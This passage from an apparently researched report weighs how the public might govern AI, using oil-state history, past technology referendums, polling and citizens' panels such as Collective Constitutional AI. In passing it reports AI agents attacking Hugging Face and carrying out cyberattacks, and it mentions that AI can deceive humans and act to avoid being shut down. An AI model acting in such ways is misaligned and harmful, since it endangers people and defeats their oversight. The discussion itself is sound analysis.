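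Those institutions later helped Norway limit its spending of oil money. Since the 1990s it has saved its oil revenue in a fund, and under a rule adopted in 2001 the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return. Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes, rather than through cash payments like those in Alaska and Iran. Parliament could abandon the rule by a simple vote, but governments of different parties have kept it because they found it in their interest to do so, or too embarrassing to break it.

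Norway had good institutions before it found oil, but it was also already fairly rich. In Ross's figures, oil appears to do little harm to rich countries, so Norway's income may deserve some of the credit for how well it managed. The United States now has both advantages. Still, Norway's example is a better argument for settling how to share AI's profits before they become enormous than for trusting an old democracy to manage when the time comes.

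### Where oil and AI differ

Drago and Laine point out that an oil state still needs soldiers and officials. Ross found that oil-rich states spent more on their armed forces, but he found no evidence that they had more or fewer soldiers. Their rulers still depended on those soldiers to obey. Iran's shah had enormous oil revenues and one of the strongest armies in the Middle East when the country's oil workers went on strike in late 1978. The strike cut off much of the revenue, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell.

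An AI system that ran the oilfields would not have joined the strike, and automated soldiers would not have declared themselves neutral. In this respect AI is probably more dangerous than oil wealth, though it may be less dangerous in others. Most oil states were poor and undemocratic when the money arrived, whereas the leading AI companies are mostly in a rich democracy whose citizens are used to voting governments out. Whoever controls the territory also controls the income from oil, while software can be copied and may become cheap enough for many people to own.

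### A city decides on genetic engineering

The public has sometimes taken part in decisions about a technology before anyone knew how dangerous it was. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such experiments, and the city appointed a review board of local residents.

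The board had to judge whether the research would endanger public health in the city. Its eight members included a doctor, a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, but nobody who did the research. They spent about 100 hours hearing evidence and discussing it. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the federal safety guidelines, with some extra precautions.

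Their advice was not binding, but the council made it law the next month. The law covered every laboratory in Cambridge, including private ones, while the federal guidelines applied only to research with federal funding. The feared epidemic never came. Biotechnology companies began to settle there within a few years, and Cambridge became one of the industry's main centres. Clear local rules may have attracted them, though Harvard and MIT surely attracted them more.

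This case does not fit the fear raised in Townhall that ordinary people will block whatever frightens them. The residents had time, access to experts on both sides and the option of saying yes with conditions. But their task was to consider only the risk to their own city, not whether humans should redesign living things at all. If they had said no, researchers could have carried on in the next town.

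### Austria votes on a finished reactor

By 1978 Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but had not yet started it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky held a referendum on the necessary law on 5 November, expecting to win. Voters rejected the law by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes, on a turnout of 64 per cent.

The result was binding, and the government obeyed it. In December parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a new referendum approved one, and in 1999 it added a ban to the constitution. The plant has never produced nuclear power. Austria lost the billions of schillings it had spent and built a coal-fired power station nearby, so the refusal harmed health and the climate as well as taxpayers.

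Some Austrians used the reactor referendum to vote on Chancellor Kreisky. He had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they had nothing against reactors. He lost but stayed in office, and won the next election with a larger majority. The vote is still the strongest historical answer to the claim that a country cannot stop a technology once it has paid for it. But companies have invested far more in AI, and Austria had substitutes for the electricity it gave up. Austria also could not vote on the reactors its neighbours built close to the border, and a small country that objects to superintelligence is in roughly the same position.

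### Britain asks about genetically modified crops

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. An independent board organised it, and hundreds of local meetings took place in about six weeks. The government promised to respond to the results but did not commit to following them.

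Around 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half said they never wanted such crops grown in Britain. People with strong views were the most likely to take part, so the responses were a poor measure of national opinion. The organisers also held small discussion groups for people who had not been involved in the issue. They were less hostile at first, but they too grew more worried about the risks as they learned more, though they accepted some of the possible benefits.

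In March 2004 the British government decided there was no scientific case for a complete ban on genetically modified crops. It approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions, and turned down the other crops under review. Within weeks the maize's maker, Bayer, gave up its plans to sell it in Britain, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have still not grown a genetically modified crop commercially.

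Critics could reasonably say the debate was expensive and ignored, but most participants got the outcome they wanted. Supermarkets had begun removing modified ingredients from their own products several years earlier because shoppers objected, and farmers had little reason to plant crops they might not be able to sell. Townhall's argument about markets was right in this case. Customers had more influence than the consultation because they could refuse the food.

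### What a few cases can support

Three cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Cambridge shows that lay people do not always refuse a frightening technology, and Austria shows that a binding vote can stop an expensive one. But the cases cannot show how often the public decides well, partly because researchers remember the dramatic episodes and forget the hearings that changed nothing. They also cannot show whether the method or the circumstances produced the outcome. Cambridge's board might have recommended a ban if the technology had been nuclear power, and a less popular chancellor than Kreisky might have lost the Austrian vote by a wide margin.

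The studies of the vote and of oil have many more observations, but not all of them are independent. The revolutions of 1848 spread across much of Europe within months, and the oil nationalisations of the 1970s came in a single wave. Together, these cases support a modest bet that people do better when they get binding rights before the money arrives and while they can still refuse something. None of them shows a public winning such rights after it had nothing left to refuse.

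## What people say they want in surveys

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that they want stricter rules for it. They agree much less about who should make the rules. Only a few surveys have included the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

### How fast AI should develop

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the unease, because younger people use AI more and are more pessimistic about it. Among adults under 30, 48 per cent expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared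 with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll from May in which 71 per cent of respondents said AI was moving too fast. But people can mean different things by "too fast". A parent might be thinking of chatbots at her child's school, while a programmer might be thinking of the race to superintelligence.

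In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing. Nearly a third were unsure or did not answer. The poll ended on 20 September, about a week after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

In the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, which 23 per cent chose. The first figure is a judgement on the companies and the second a choice between priorities, so neither means that three-quarters of Americans want a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published the same week,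 concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Whether to build superintelligence

The most detailed American survey on this question is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

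*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, breaks down the 64 per cent. It shows that 30 per cent of respondents said "never", while about 34 per cent would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions. Garrison Lovely was confident that voters would refuse to build such a technology. On these figures, most would refuse today, but fewer than a third would refuse permanently.

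Respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI, including that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", so it was not one-sided. But respondents answered just after this short briefing, which most voters have not had.

On 22 October 2025, three days after publishing the survey, the Future of Life Institute released a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By late July 2026 the statement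 had 71,390 signatories, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, though signatories select themselves.

The Statement puts the burden on the builder, as Lazar and Pascal would. It gives the public a veto over lifting the ban, but the public could not lift it without the scientists' agreement. It does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or whether a poll would be enough. The survey doesn't help much with these questions, because the answers that make up the 64 per cent mention proof of safety but not public consent.

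### Who should decide

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent rated it at least 6 out of 10, including 48 per cent who gave it 10. The researchers then asked whom people would trust with such systems. Fox News asked a similar question in a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

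| Survey | Question, in brief | Most common answer | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Who would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | None of the above | Multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships |
| Future of Life Institute | Who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI? | International scientific organisations | National regulators, then independent scientific organisations |
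| Balara | Who should oversee AI? | The tech industry (28 per cent) | State governments (26 per cent), Congress (24 per cent) |

The tech industry came first in the Fox News poll because supporters of government oversight were split among three answers. Together, those answers drew 61 per cent, including the 11 per cent who chose the president. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, which also listed scientific organisations, tech companies came fourth.

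Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. That is probably what many people meant, but someone who trusts nobody on the list would naturally choose it too. When Bryson Gillette asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five said no one.

Neither the RAND survey nor the Fox News survey gave respondents the option of a referendum, a citizens' panel or any other way for the public to decide. The results therefore can't show whether people would rather decide themselves or leave the decision to someone they trust.

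### Wanting rules from people they distrust

In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8 per cent in companies. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27 per cent of adults trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, according to a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University.

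CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October 2026 that included 3,526 registered voters. In the poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI. But 57 per cent of voters said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress.

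These views are consistent. People who distrust companies have a reason to want rules, and they can believe that Congress should write them while expecting it to do the job badly. Pew's question about regulating "effectively" concerns competence rather than the right to govern. Some of the distrust also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the parties have switched positions since 2024, when a Democrat was president.

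In Bryson Gillette's results, Americans trust university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies and researchers at nonprofits. In separate work with SCSP, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, Gallup found that majorities support testing by independent experts and developing AI in cooperation with other countries. People may trust international bodies partly because those bodies have not had a chance to disappoint them, since none supervises frontier AI yet. Scientists can judge whether a system is likely to be safe, but they have no special authority on whether its benefits are worth millions of lost jobs.

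In the RAND survey, people who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while those who cared more about monitoring tended to favour multinational partnerships.

### Where countries differ

*Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, with Indonesia at 76 per cent and Singapore at 81.

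Enthusiasm for AI also varies between countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers 30 countries, finds that the countries where people are most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where people most expect it to help their economies. In Britain, the share who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). Worldwide, however, the share rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

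How much people have heard about AI also varies by country. In a survey of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. But no more than three in ten adults in any of the 25 countries said they were mainly excited about its growing use.

Singaporeans' high trust in their government to regulate AI may reflect general confidence in that government, or reluctance to criticise it to a pollster. Even Indonesians who trust their own government to regulate AI depend on decisions made by the US government, which most Americans don't trust to regulate it.

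### The same public, two answers

The RAND survey asked about leadership by itself, and 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at least 6 out of 10. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 made people choose between leadership and safety, and only 23 per cent put staying ahead first.

Opinion may have changed in the 18 months between the two surveys, a period that included the attack on Hugging Face. But a Fox News survey in December 2025, before the attack, found much the same as Reuters. Eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Most Americans apparently want leadership and safety, and choose safety if they can't have both. Quoting only the RAND figure to support a race, or only Reuters to support a slowdown, would leave out part of what the public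 thinks.

Sponsors can choose questions that suit them. The AI Policy Institute, which says it believes in proactive government regulation, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would probably oppose an off switch unless they heard about its drawbacks. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes another of the institute's polls, in which the share who wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether was about twice the 30 per cent who said "never" in a Future of Life Institute survey. Both sponsors worry about advanced AI, so the gap probably has more to do with the questions than with the sponsors' views. The Future of Life Institute's survey let people choose development after proof of safety, and many did.

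Pollsters still find a general demand for rules when their sponsors aren't advocating for them. Those working for Fox News, Reuters and a think tank that wants America to stay competitive all found majorities for caution or regulation.

### How settled these opinions are

Many respondents have not thought much about frontier AI. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. Less than 0.5 per cent mentioned AI agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face five months later.

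Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 73 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported regulating AI like medicines, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause had 64 per cent support, and regulating AI like software had more. More than a third must therefore have backed both regulatory approaches, although software usually reaches the public with far less testing than a drug.

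Opinion can also change quickly. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in under a year.

Defenders of public judgement can reply that people do not need to understand neural networks to have firm views about risk and fairness. In the Fox News poll, 44 per cent of voters expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years, while 20 per cent expected it to reduce inequality. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents, more than four in ten of each group expected an increase. Some basic attitudes have also been stable. Reuters and Ipsos found in October 2026 that 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, roughly the same as in August 2025. In Pew's surveys, 59 per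 cent of respondents distrusted AI companies in both 2024 and 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that attitudes across 32 countries have changed little since 2023.

Knowing more about AI might make people even more cautious. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72 per cent of the high scorers thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, against 49 per cent of the low scorers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people earned marks for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so the test partly measured whether they had heard about the dangers. Respondents who called themselves advanced or expert in AI were less cautious, and 46 per cent of them supported unrestricted development.

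The public's caution about AI and distrust of AI companies look fairly settled, while which regulator people prefer depends on the answers a survey offers. A government could reasonably cite these surveys to support stricter rules, but would have much weaker grounds for claiming that the public had chosen a particular regulator or treaty.

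## What citizens' panels on AI have found and changed

Companies and governments have run several citizens' panels and similar exercises on AI since 2023, though most left out part of the usual procedure. These exercises have led to a few changes in the rules for chatbots, but no sponsor has yet shown that an exercise altered a major decision about AI.

### How a panel works

Organisers usually post invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. Most people ignore them, so the organisers hold a second draw among those who reply, adjusting the odds to make the panel resemble the population. Suppose 800 people volunteer for 60 places, and 480 of them are graduates in a country where 40 per cent of adults are. The organisers would draw 24 graduates and 36 others, giving each graduate a one in 20 chance and everyone else about one in nine. This corrects for education but not for the volunteers'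 greater interest in the subject.

The members then hear from experts and campaigners on different sides and question them. They talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps confident speakers from taking over. The groups draft proposals, and the whole panel amends them and votes. Finally, the organisers deliver the results to a parliament, ministry or company, which usually doesn't have to act on them.

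Sponsors of panels on other subjects have responded very differently. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66 per cent voted for the change. Irish politicians had avoided the question for decades, so the assembly probably influenced them. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate panel's proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

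AI panels should be judged by whether the sponsor made a decision it would not otherwise have made. This is hard to tell from outside, because a sponsor can adopt the recommendations it already liked and credit the public.

### Anthropic asks for a constitution

OpenAI started first, in May 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. It said the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winning teams reported that participants' opinions could change from one day to the next, and that people without good internet access were hard to reach. OpenAI set up a small team to continue the work, so the grants changed its research plans, but it did not point to a model that behaved differently as a result.

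Anthropic tried to go further that year by training a model on rules the public had written. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. Anthropic already trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two possible answers better fits a written principle, and training then favours answers of that kind. Anthropic's employees had compiled the list of principles, called the constitution.

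*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers used public input to write a version of a chatbot's constitution. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave on Polis, a free online platform, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

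Participants got instructions and a page of answers to common questions but, unlike members of a full citizens' panel, heard no expert witnesses and had no discussion. The organisers also screened out people who had neither read about nor discussed generative AI, because such people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in trial runs. This made the exercise workable but excluded many people whom AI might affect even though they had not chosen to use it.

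The invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", presupposed the chatbot. Nobody asked participants whether companies should pursue more powerful systems at all, the question Lazar and Pascal want democracies to answer first. The moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered offensive, irrelevant or technically impossible. One statement they removed would have barred people with criminal records from using AI, a proposal about access that a legislature could have debated.

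### Finding agreement across groups

Polis groups participants by how they vote, and in this exercise it found two groups. The organisers wanted statements that both groups liked, so they ranked each statement by its estimated support in one group multiplied by its estimated support in the other.

For each group, Polis estimates support by adding 1 to the number who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then dividing the first figure by the second. This stops a few votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and agreed with it, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100 per cent. With 100 voters in each group, the adjustment hardly changes the estimate.

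| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 130 | 96/102 × 36/102 ≈ 0.33 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 | 61/102 × 61/102 ≈ 0.36 |

Statement A has more votes, but B ranks higher because A's support is so uneven between the groups. Neither would have come close to inclusion in the public constitution, where the lowest score was 0.723. No group's support can exceed 100 per cent, so a statement needed at least 72 per cent in each group, or about 85 per cent in each if both supported it equally. The organisers arrived at this threshold by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then taking statements from the top of the public's list until they had the same number.

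*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring addresses part of this objection, because 65 per cent support overall wasn't enough for statement A. But it protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form their own group. If people with a rare disability made up 2 per cent of each group, they could all oppose a statement without affecting its rank much.

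The rule also has a drawback for everyone else, because it discards statements that divide people. One statement asked the AI to prioritize the common good over individual rights, and another asked it to prioritize personal liberty over collective welfare. Both failed, so the public constitution doesn't address the choice between them. A chatbot can perhaps avoid taking sides on that, but a government has to when it decides how to tax AI companies.

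### What the public's rules did to the model

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's constitution and the company's overlapped by roughly half. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe what the AI should do more than what it shouldn't. Anthropic then trained two small research models that differed only in which constitution they used. This was an unusually good design because the model trained on the company's constitution showed what would have happened without the public's input.

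The two models differed little. They did equally well at language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less bias on a standard test of stereotypes about nine social characteristics, with some of the largest reductions on disability. When someone raised a contentious topic, it was more likely to reframe the matter positively than to refuse. But both models' answers were closer to those of American liberals than to those of conservatives, so a constitution from a representative sample did not produce a politically representative model.

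One possible reason is that the training could only partly instill the public's principles. Anthropic used the same set of practice questions for both models, which it later said was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may never have come up. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. In 2025, *C3AI* still reported that researchers had yet to investigate how well models obey particular principles. Even when the public writes the rules, it therefore depends on the company to make the model follow them and to report honestly whether it does.

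When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people. That passes the test, because it gave a product used by millions a principle that the company's own constitution had lacked. But the change is very small, given that about half of the exercise's results differed from the company's constitution. Anthropic's later, larger efforts have mostly asked people for their views, not for rules. The company has had an AI interviewer question 81,000 Claude users, and it has surveyed Americans and reports that they want accountability from the companies building AI.

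### Meta and Belgium

Meta came closer to the full procedure in October 2023, when it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a Community Forum on chatbots. Participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same questionnaire before and after. Majorities were willing to let chatbots behave like humans and draw on past conversations if users knew about it.

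Meta said the results would inform its work on generative AI. But participants had approved things that a company selling chatbots would want to do anyway, so Meta would have given up little by following their advice. The forum would be more convincing evidence of public influence if participants had rejected something profitable and Meta had then dropped it.

Belgium's government held a panel on AI in early 2024, while the country chaired meetings of European Union ministers. Sixty residents, chosen by lot, met over three weekends and drew up recommendations for the EU. They were open to AI but wanted people to stay in control of it. Negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, which limited what the panel could change. The panel could still influence how governments applied the law and what they did next, though nobody has traced a particular decision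 to it.

### A machine that drafts for the group

Panels are expensive partly because skilled people have to run them. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do part of this work by drafting a statement that a divided group can accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

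Each person in a small group wrote down their opinion on a question of British public policy. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then showed the group the statements with the highest predicted rankings overall. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

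More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. A further trial, with people chosen to mirror the British population, gave similar results. The researchers also found that the revised statements incorporated criticisms from members in the minority, which is evidence that the machine did not simply write down the majority view.

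The human mediators were participants with a cash incentive, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a trained facilitator. The machine also could not check facts or keep people to the point. Group members never talked to one another, so they may have missed meeting someone who disagrees with them and turns out to be reasonable, which people often value in a panel. No decision depended on the outcome, and people may compromise more readily over wording than over their own taxes.

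Such a system could make it affordable to consult thousands of people instead of 60, which would be a clear gain on most subjects. But a panel on how to regulate Google would have good reason to refuse a mediator that Google built.

### OpenAI tests its rules on the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They didn't read the Spec. Each saw between five and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings.

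A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most over political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with how one model applied the rules. OpenAI concedes that another model might have applied them differently, and that this model's earlier training on human preference data may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

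Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Since OpenAI says it changed the Spec because of these disagreements, this exercise probably passes the test more clearly than any other run by a company. However, some amendments only clarified existing wording, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final versions were what they had meant.

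OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. Neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override the highest rules. One sensible reason for limiting public input is that a participant ranking four answers to a single political question has no reason to consider how mass persuasion could affect an election. But it means the public had less influence over the rules with higher stakes.

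A thousand people advised on the tone and limits of a chatbot's answers, while OpenAI still decided which models to train and when to release them. OpenAI therefore claims too much for this exercise in *Our approach to the Model Spec* when it presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

### California asks everyone

The largest government effort of 2026 was Engaged California, a state programme for online deliberation. It began after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, when more than 900 people affected by the fires weighed 19 options for recovery. The *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026) claims that the participants' plan is "visibly shaping decisions", such as putting power lines underground and speeding up building permits. However, the piece describes the pilot as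 "our" work, and officials might well have buried power lines after a disastrous fire anyway.

On 7 May 2026 the state opened the programme to all Californians for the first time, with a questionnaire on AI and work. It closed on 2 July, and smaller discussion groups followed. On 21 May, while the questionnaire was still open, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. This was a firmer promise than any of the companies had made in advance, although the agencies would judge what was practicable.

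According to Engaged California's *What we heard*, over 2,700 people, about one Californian in 14,000, took part in the surveys and discussions. The organisers drew the discussion groups by lottery from volunteers, but anyone could fill in the questionnaire, so its results mostly reflect people who cared enough to find it. An open website is also vulnerable to fraud. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can inflate or fake public input, and says states should guard against this while using AI to improve deliberation.

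*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support. Participants wanted accountability from AI companies for the harm they cause, protection for people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and rules on where and how AI can be used safely. None is specifically about jobs, even though the exercise was about work. The programme's supporters had hoped it would make people face hard choices, such as whether to protect existing jobs or pay for retraining, but themes this broad do not show how people would choose.

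Five weeks later, on 18 November, Newsom published far more detailed recommendations, including a state power to shut down dangerous AI systems and mandatory testing by independent auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of four experts drew up the recommendations after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. They fit the public's wish for accountability and safety rules, but almost any strict proposal would, and surveys had found that wish long before Engaged California asked.

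Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, will decide what happens next. In a statement in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), he promises to build on the work of "Governor Newsom's panel", meaning the experts. He could still use the public's findings, but so far the exercise has not visibly changed a decision about AI.

### The law meant to make it last

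The programme itself is more likely to outlast him. *AB 2103* (CalMatters, 2026), a law passed in September, makes Engaged California a permanent part of the state's Office of Data and Innovation from 1 January 2027. The Speaker of the Assembly, the leader of the state Senate or the Secretary of Government Operations can choose a topic, which must be one the state could reasonably act on. Outside organisations may give money, but donors cannot help select the topic or join the deliberation, which should stop an AI company from paying for a discussion of its own regulation and then steering it.

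The programme is permanent, but the office has to run a deliberation only if the legislature votes money for it, another state body pays, or the governor has declared an emergency. An early version of the bill would have let the office pick topics and spend outside donations without waiting for the legislature, but lawmakers removed both powers. Residents can't put a topic on the agenda either, so the programme will not take up AI unless the legislature's leaders or the governor's officials want it to.

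No agency has to adopt a recommendation, or even reply to one. But the office must report to the legislature every year on whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped. This may be the law's most useful part. Outsiders have struggled to judge all of these exercises because sponsors announce what they heard but seldom report what they did about it. An annual record would at least show which advice the state had dropped, though it would not prove that the advice it followed made a difference.

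### Is it market research?

Critics say that the AI companies' exercises are market research described in democratic language, in which a company asks people what they think and then makes its own decision. The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues warned in 2020 against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its decisions look fairer than they are. The charge fits much of the evidence. The companies wrote the questions, chose the participants or hired someone to do so, and kept the right to reject the participants' recommendations. They also learned commercially useful information, such as that users want honest and unbiased answers.

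OpenAI argues that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. In a policy memo on its exercise, Anthropic argued that building public input directly into a model makes it more representative, accountable and transparent. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* adds that written principles let ordinary people understand the rules and help shape them, which older training methods made difficult.

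Some of the sponsors' conduct suggests that the exercises were more than market research. Market researchers normally keep their findings from competitors, but Anthropic and OpenAI published their data along with long lists of their own mistakes. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the 2023 exercise under criteria it had chosen with Anthropic, and it removed suggestions about what the product should be able to do, which are the ones a marketing department would have wanted most. OpenAI acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps might not be legitimate enough.

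The charge is unfair to the research but accurate about who holds the power. Participants had nothing to withhold if the company ignored them. A sponsor could change that by promising beforehand to adopt any proposal that won, say, 80 per cent support, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Some reformers would go further and give a standing citizens' council authority over the constitutions that guide AI models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made such a commitment, although adopting the public's answers to most of their questions would have required very little of them.

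## What voters and unions have decided so far

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Local officials have to follow the results, whereas citizens' panels on AI can only advise. According to National Law Review, voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. Other counts put the total at 45 or 47 measures, again with only one town siding with the industry.

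### Forty votes for limits

The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) exaggerates, because no state voted as a whole and many of the measures still allow some data centres. The most common type of measure in the Midwest capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. That cap allows a conventional data centre but not the huge campuses that AI companies want. Critics say the figure has no clear technical basis.

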